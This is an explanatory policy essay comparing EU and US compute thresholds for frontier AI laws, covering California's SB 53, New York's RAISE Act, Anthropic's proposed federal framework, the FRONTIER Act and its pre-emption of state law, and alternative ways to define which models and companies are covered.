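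Epoch AI doesn't discuss regulation as a motive, and the dates make it an unlikely one. President Trump revoked the federal order with the 10^26 threshold in January 2025, and OpenAI released GPT-5 that August. California did not enact SB 53 until September, and New York's governor did not sign the RAISE Act until December. OpenAI might have anticipated these laws, but it would have gained little by keeping GPT-5 under 10^26. If GPT-4.5 was already above the threshold, OpenAI would be a frontier developer anyway, and keeping GPT-5 below it would mainly let the company avoid a transparency report. SB 53 allows companies to include that report in the system cards (documents describing a model's abilities and limits) that large developers already publish.

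A smaller GPT-5 would not have avoided the EU's duties either. At Clark's prices, the $22 million in Epoch AI's illustration would pay for about 2 × 10^25 operations, twice the EU threshold. According to Epoch AI, most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than about 6 × 10^25 operations, three times GPT-4's compute. Leading models have therefore not clustered just below 10^26, and a developer that wanted only to avoid the US threshold could have used considerably more compute.

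The technical explanation can be tested. Epoch AI expected training compute to rise again once developers learned to scale up post-training, and predicted that GPT-6, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026, would probably use more than GPT-4.5 did. A published total for GPT-6 would help to check that prediction. If the leading companies' main models stayed just under 10^26 operations for several generations while their budgets grew, the legal explanation would become much more plausible.

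### Lobbying over who the laws cover

Changing a law's definitions can free a company from duties without the company having to use less compute, and there is good evidence that companies tried to do this in California. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote on 11 September 2025 that the legislature had narrowed SB 53 "to address opposition concerns". Besides raising the revenue test, the amendments removed foundation models below the compute threshold from the law, so a company with one frontier model no longer had duties for its smaller ones. They also limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause harm, which helps to explain why SB 53 probably did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack.

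Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, also reports that lobbying by the technology industry weakened the law. The committee lists the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and Chamber of Progress among the opponents and Anthropic as a supporter, but does not say which organisation won which change.

Some of the lobbying would have widened the law's coverage. The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet objected that the revenue test left out small developers, and they cited DeepSeek as proof that a small company could build a powerful and risky model. They wanted the law to depend on a model's risk instead of its developer's size. They may have been sincerely concerned about safety, but this change would also have extended the heaviest duties to the smaller rivals of large companies. The three groups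 also asked the legislature to make clear that a developer has no duties for a model that an unaffiliated company has substantially modified. Anthropic, by contrast, praised the bill for sparing smaller companies. In the passages the committee quotes, neither Anthropic nor the three groups asked for a compute threshold other than 10^26.

The changes to New York's RAISE Act are well documented, but the lobbying behind them is not. The act as first signed still based its tests on training costs, according to Kilpatrick's *From Transparency to Oversight*. When Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025, her memo announced an agreement with the legislature on "certain clarifications", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). She signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE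 Act for Frontier AI Models*.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes New York's switch to a revenue test like California's. The change helped companies that spend heavily on training but earn little. At Clark's price, a single run of 10^26 operations would have exceeded the original threshold of 100 million dollars in training costs, so a start-up that paid for one would have faced the full set of duties. Under the amended law, it can train the same model with only the lighter duties.

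## Should the two lines be brought together, and how?

EU and US laws would still cover different models if they used the same compute threshold, because US coverage also depends on a company's revenue and may not count compute spent on synthetic data. Anthropic has made the most developed proposal for closing the gap, a federal US threshold of 10^25 operations that would apply only to very large developers. The main bill in the House of Representatives keeps 10^26 and would let officials raise it but not lower it. The European Commission can raise or lower its own threshold and has so far left it at 10^25.

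### Lowering the US threshold

In its *Advanced AI Framework*, published in June, Anthropic (2026) proposed a federal law covering developers that build models taking more than 10^25 FLOP to train and have either annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research and development budget above $1 billion. These developers would have to test their models for catastrophic risks, publish a risk report at least every six months, and hire an independent evaluator.

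The best argument for 10^25 is that, as algorithms improve, developers need less compute to reach the same capability. If Sam McCandlish is right that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, a leading developer is already releasing models below the US threshold.

The proposal would most affect big companies whose models all fall between the thresholds. Epoch AI's mid-2025 estimates put Meta and Nvidia in that position, and both are large enough to meet the size condition. They would go from no duties under the state laws to the full set of federal duties, unless they have since trained a model above 10^26.

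The change would be smaller for a company that already has a model above 10^26. Its other models would come under the law, but under Anthropic's framework a model needs a system card only if it is materially more capable than the developer's earlier models in a listed risk area, or has materially weaker safeguards than a comparable earlier model. A cheaper and weaker model would usually appear only in the six-monthly risk report, which must cover every model the company offers to customers.

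Some developers would have fewer duties if the federal law replaced California's. Suppose a start-up trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, earns $20 million a year and spends $800 million a year on research. California now requires it to produce a transparency report and report incidents. Because it would not meet Anthropic's size condition, it would have no such duties in the United States under the federal law, although it would still have the EU's full duties if it sold the model there.

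### David Sacks's objection

In October 2026 Politico reported that Anthropic had shown members of Congress a draft bill. An Anthropic spokesperson told Reuters that the draft represented the June proposals, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The bill would let the Commerce Department ask a federal judge to halt a model that posed an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage.

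Sacks objected that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", in a post quoted by 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He allowed that some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies. At the end of November, EconoTimes reported, he added that the rules might favour established companies because well-funded ones could absorb the costs more easily than smaller rivals.

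The size condition in Anthropic's framework answers most of this. A start-up can train a model with 10^25 operations for about 10 million dollars in chip time, at Clark's prices, and stay outside the law until its AI revenue or research spending becomes very large. But the draft bill may not contain the same condition. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) calls the bill an early, private draft and takes its description of the size condition from the June framework. If the draft relies on compute alone, Sacks is right that it would reach small companies, but outsiders can't check this until the text is published.

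Sacks is partly right to say "eventually", even with the revenue test. A run of 10^25 operations costs about 2 percent of $500 million, so a company that meets the test can easily afford one. As software companies add AI features, more of their sales may also count as "AI-derived", a term that the framework's section on scope does not define. The law could therefore spread to many established software companies that train their own models, though not to most start-ups. Anthropic proposes that a government agency review the criteria at least once a year, which would give the agency a chance to notice the law spreading in this way.

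### The FRONTIER Act and pre-emption of state laws

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced a competing bill in July 2026. According to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, it turns one part of their earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, into legislative text. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the earlier draft kept the states' threshold of 10^26 operations and also required every frontier developer to meet a revenue test.

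The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) also keeps 10^26, but its basic duties apply to any developer above that figure, whatever its revenue. It adds two higher tiers based on revenue and AI development spending over the previous 36 months. A "large" developer has revenue above $50 million and spending of at least $1 billion, and a "very large" one has revenue above $5 billion and spending of at least $10 billion. Large developers must publish a risk framework and have an outside auditor check every year that they follow it. Very large ones must also hire a licensed organisation to judge whether their safety measures are adequate.

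These tiers would cover a well-funded start-up that falls below California's revenue threshold. A company with $60 million in revenue and $1.5 billion in AI spending over three years would be large under the federal bill but well below California's $500 million. Some companies that are large in California would not be large under the bill, such as one with $600 million in annual revenue and $700 million in AI spending over three years.

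The FRONTIER Act would not cover any model between 10^25 and 10^26 operations. It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who could raise the threshold by regulation but not lower it. The Under Secretary would have to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency when setting the threshold. Better algorithms are normally a reason to lower a compute threshold, but under the bill only Congress could do that.

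The bill would also pre-empt, or override, state law on the same subject. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that states could not impose new substantive obligations on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside auditing or incident reporting. It lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of the laws this clause targets. States could still regulate the companies and people who use AI, protect children and set rules for their own purchases.

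The word "new" might exempt existing state laws from pre-emption, although the summary's list of targets suggests otherwise. Either way, California probably could not lower its threshold to 10^25, because that would impose new obligations on developers. Pre-emption would therefore keep the US threshold at or above 10^26. If the Under Secretary raised the figure to 10^27 and the EU left its threshold unchanged, the gap would grow from a factor of 10 to 100.

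Anthropic's draft would also override some state laws. In June the company had said that Congress should displace state law only with a federal regime at least as strong as the strongest measures in Anthropic's framework. If the draft combines 10^25 with the size condition, the gap would close for the largest companies and remain for everyone else. CNA reported that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the October draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, so the bill with the lower compute threshold is not necessarily the stricter one.

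The case for pre-emption is that a company would follow one set of rules instead of a different set in each state. But states could no longer act when Congress did not, and Congress had yet to pass a federal AI law when Anthropic's draft became public. Members of both parties object to pre-emption. Representative Chip Roy, a conservative Republican, called it a "non-starter" in response to the June draft, according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Democrats have also resisted it, and the Senate has a separate draft by John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*.

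### Raising the EU threshold

The Commission could instead close the gap by raising its own threshold to 10^26. The presumption of systemic risk would then no longer apply to 21 of the 25 models for which Epoch AI had numerical estimates in mid-2025, including Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4.5. Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4 would stay above the threshold. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models would probably fall below it too, if McCandlish counted compute as the EU does.

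A smaller increase in the EU threshold would mainly help companies behind the leaders. If it rose to 3 × 10^25, five of the ten models named earlier as lying between the two thresholds would fall below it. Those five come from Huawei, Nvidia, ByteDance and Mistral, while the models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Zhipu would stay above it.

The best reason to raise the threshold is the number of models it would cover. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that 165 models will exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and many of them would be far behind the most capable. Unless providers successfully contested the presumption, the Commission's AI Office would have to supervise all of these models, which would leave it less time for the dangerous ones.

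The strongest objection to a higher EU threshold is that the Commission would no longer receive notifications for the range in which, if McCandlish is right, Anthropic has probably been building most of its products. A higher threshold would also loosen the one-third rule. A company that cannot learn how much compute went into a systemic-risk model could add about 3.3 × 10^25 operations, instead of 3.3 × 10^24, without becoming a provider.

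Not all outside advice favours raising the EU threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos want lower thresholds for distilled and enlarged models. The EU kept its threshold at 10^25 operations when it amended the AI Act in 2026.

There is a good case for waiting before raising the EU threshold. The Commission gained its enforcement powers only in August 2026, and it can already exempt a model whose provider shows that its capabilities are ordinary. The number of providers that succeed with this argument for models between 1 and 3 × 10^25 operations will give the Commission evidence for or against raising the threshold.

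### Thresholds that change over time

Any fixed threshold will become outdated, so the power to change it matters as much as the number. In 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a threshold of 10^26 operations for a federal testing programme. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the energy secretary could propose a new definition under their bill, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have given officials more power. In the text archived by AGORA, a state agency could set new thresholds by regulation, and the original definition would apply until it did.

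| Law or proposal | Threshold | Who could change it | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | European Commission | Up or down |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | State legislature, after yearly advice from a state department | Up or down |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | 10^26 | Under Secretary of Commerce | Up only |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill (proposed) | 10^26 | Energy secretary, with the approval of Congress | Up or down |
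| Anthropic's framework (proposed) | 10^25 | An agency reviews the criteria yearly; its power to change the number is unspecified | Unspecified |

A law could also tie the threshold to the largest training run so far, for example by covering every model trained with more than a tenth as much compute. This would keep regulators' workload steady. In Kumar and Manning's forecast, about 14 to 16 new models a year fall within a factor of ten of the largest run, while the number above any fixed threshold keeps growing.

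The effect would depend on the size of the largest training run, which few people know. If the largest run is Grok 4's estimated 5 × 10^26 operations, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25. That would bring GPT-4.5 under US law and release Llama 3.1 405B from the EU presumption. If the largest run is 10^27, the figure Sacks gave for leading models, the threshold would be 10^26, and GPT-4.5 would be outside both regimes on Epoch AI's estimate. A developer would need to know its rivals' secret totals to work out whether it had duties.

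A relative threshold would also create a new form of avoidance. A company could exempt its smaller models, and those of its competitors, from the rules by training one extremely large model. The most serious objection is that a model capable of helping someone make a biological weapon does not become safer when another company trains a larger one.

### Rules based on the company

A law could apply to any company that spends more than a set amount on AI research, instead of counting compute, and cover everything the company develops. Anthropic's framework and the FRONTIER Act use company size as a second condition. The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a proposed ballot initiative, relies more on company size. Its measures of scale include a valuation above $10 billion, more than $1 billion in capital raised for AI, more than 500 employees working on AI, and training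 with more than 10^26 operations.

A company-based rule would make most techniques for dividing training pointless. A developer would have the same duties whether it called its work reinforcement learning or synthetic data, and whether it sold a large model or a smaller one distilled from it. The rule would also cover models used only inside the company, whatever their compute. Companies already keep accounts of spending and revenue, and auditors check many of those accounts, but hardly anyone outside a developer can check how much compute it used.

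Such a rule would cover all of a large developer's models, including small ones trained with far fewer than 10^25 operations. It would exempt a small company's model, however capable it was. California business groups raised this problem by citing DeepSeek in their objections to SB 53's revenue test. Distillation makes the problem worse, because a company can build a capable model cheaply from the outputs of a larger company's model.

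Companies could also try to split themselves up. The FRONTIER Act adds affiliates' revenue and spending to a company's own, but it defines an affiliate by control "through an intermediary". Read literally, this definition would leave out a subsidiary that a company owns directly. A court would probably reject such an odd result, but Congress could remove the doubt by adding the word "directly".

### Tests of capability

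A law could also require capability tests and impose duties on models that reach a set level. The EU already uses capability as its legal test, and compute only creates a presumption that a model meets it. Anthropic suggests that US law may need a capability threshold later, as the compute needed to train dangerous models falls. *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms'* (Jackson, 2025) reports that *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* also recommended that lawmakers consider risk evaluations and a model's "downstream footprint", meaning its effects once people use it.

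Capability tests would cover distilled models that compute thresholds miss. A student model trained with a total of 8 × 10^24 operations could show dangerous capabilities in testing because it learned from a teacher trained with 2 × 10^26. Tests would also exclude a model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train but performed no better than much smaller ones.

Tests come late, however, because a developer has to train a model before testing it, and by then its own staff may be using it. Results also depend on how hard the testers try and how much compute the model gets for each answer. A regulator could not run expensive tests on every model uploaded to the internet, so it would still need an easy way to choose which ones to test.

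Compute could serve that purpose if the US adopted the EU's structure as well as its threshold. A model trained with more than 10^25 operations would be covered unless its developer showed that its capabilities were ordinary. This would partly address Sacks's objection, because a company behind the frontier could be exempted, but only after paying for the tests. Adding Anthropic's size condition would spare small companies that expense.

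### One way of counting

The EU and the US could keep different thresholds and still count compute in the same way. The Commission's annex is the obvious starting point because it has rules for synthetic data, merged models and failed experiments, which the state laws lack. A developer would then calculate one total and compare it with both thresholds.

If California and New York counted the compute used to generate private synthetic data, their laws would cover models now just below 10^26, such as the hypothetical model whose total rises from 8.5 × 10^25 to 1.05 × 10^26. A few models might no longer be covered, because the annex excludes the training of reward models and the state laws arguably include it. Nearly all the models between the two thresholds would remain between them.

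This change would be easier than moving either threshold, but the Commission's method has faults. For example, it makes an exception for published synthetic data, and outsiders would find it difficult to check discarded samples.

The FRONTIER Act would add to the confusion. It counts the original training run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and any other "substantial modification", but it defines that term as a significant change in how a developer deploys a model, such as releasing its weights, which takes no training compute. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write criteria for substantial modifications. Those criteria could clear up some of this, but the Act's text does not mention synthetic data.

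The bill handles two other problems better than SB 53. It drops the requirement that a frontier developer "has used, or intends to use" enough compute, so two companies that train a model together would find it harder to argue that each did only half. An emergency order against a dangerous model would also cover later models trained substantially on that model's outputs. The bill therefore addresses the risk that distillation passes on dangerous abilities, but it does not add a teacher model's compute to the total that decides which models are covered.

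### Accepting each other's paperwork

Mutual recognition would let a company satisfy one government with documents it had prepared for another. This would reduce the cost of complying with both regimes without changing which models either one covers. It could also make a lower US threshold easier to accept, since companies that sell models above 10^25 operations in Europe already have to assess them.

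Existing law does little to achieve this. SB 53 lets California's Office of Emergency Services accept reports made under a federal incident-reporting rule that is at least as strict as the state's own, but has no similar provision for EU reports. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to explain how they incorporate widely accepted international approaches. They could then reuse methods from the EU's Code of Practice, but the bill's official summary lists no provision that treats compliance with the code as compliance with the bill.

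In Europe, a provider that does not follow the code could submit the framework it wrote for California, and the Commission would decide whether that was enough. The framework would often fall short, because the EU's rules include risks, such as large-scale manipulation, that SB 53 leaves out. CSIS concludes that the EU covers more models, more risks and a wider set of harms than any US state law. Recognition would therefore work much better for EU documents in the United States than for US documents in the EU. An Illinois proposal, for example, would accept compliance with EU safety rules.

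The main objection is that one regulator would depend on another's judgement. A state that accepted EU documents would still need to receive them, and the EU and the states would need a common deadline for incident reports.

### California's review of its definitions

California will face the question first, because the California Department of Technology's first yearly recommendations on SB 53's definitions are due by 1 January 2027. The department's public comment page, *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, has a separate heading for each of the three terms that decide who has duties: "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The department could recommend a 10^25 threshold, a different way of counting or a spending test, but only the legislature could adopt any of these changes.

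Two reports published in November 2026 do not settle what the threshold should be. *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, from the Governor of California, does not include a new compute threshold among its main recommendations. CalMatters reports that the experts want state safety standards to refer to national and international ones, which might bring California's duties closer to the EU's without changing which models they cover. They also want developers to disclose how much compute they use to automate AI development. These disclosures would cover how a company uses its models instead of how it trained them, and could reveal risks from a model below either threshold.

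*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, proposes no replacement for 10^26 in its summary. It presents SB 53 as a way to collect evidence for later policy. That purpose supports covering more models at first, since California learns little about models whose developers owe it no reports. One contributor has since joined Anthropic and another OpenAI, both of which have a stake in the threshold.
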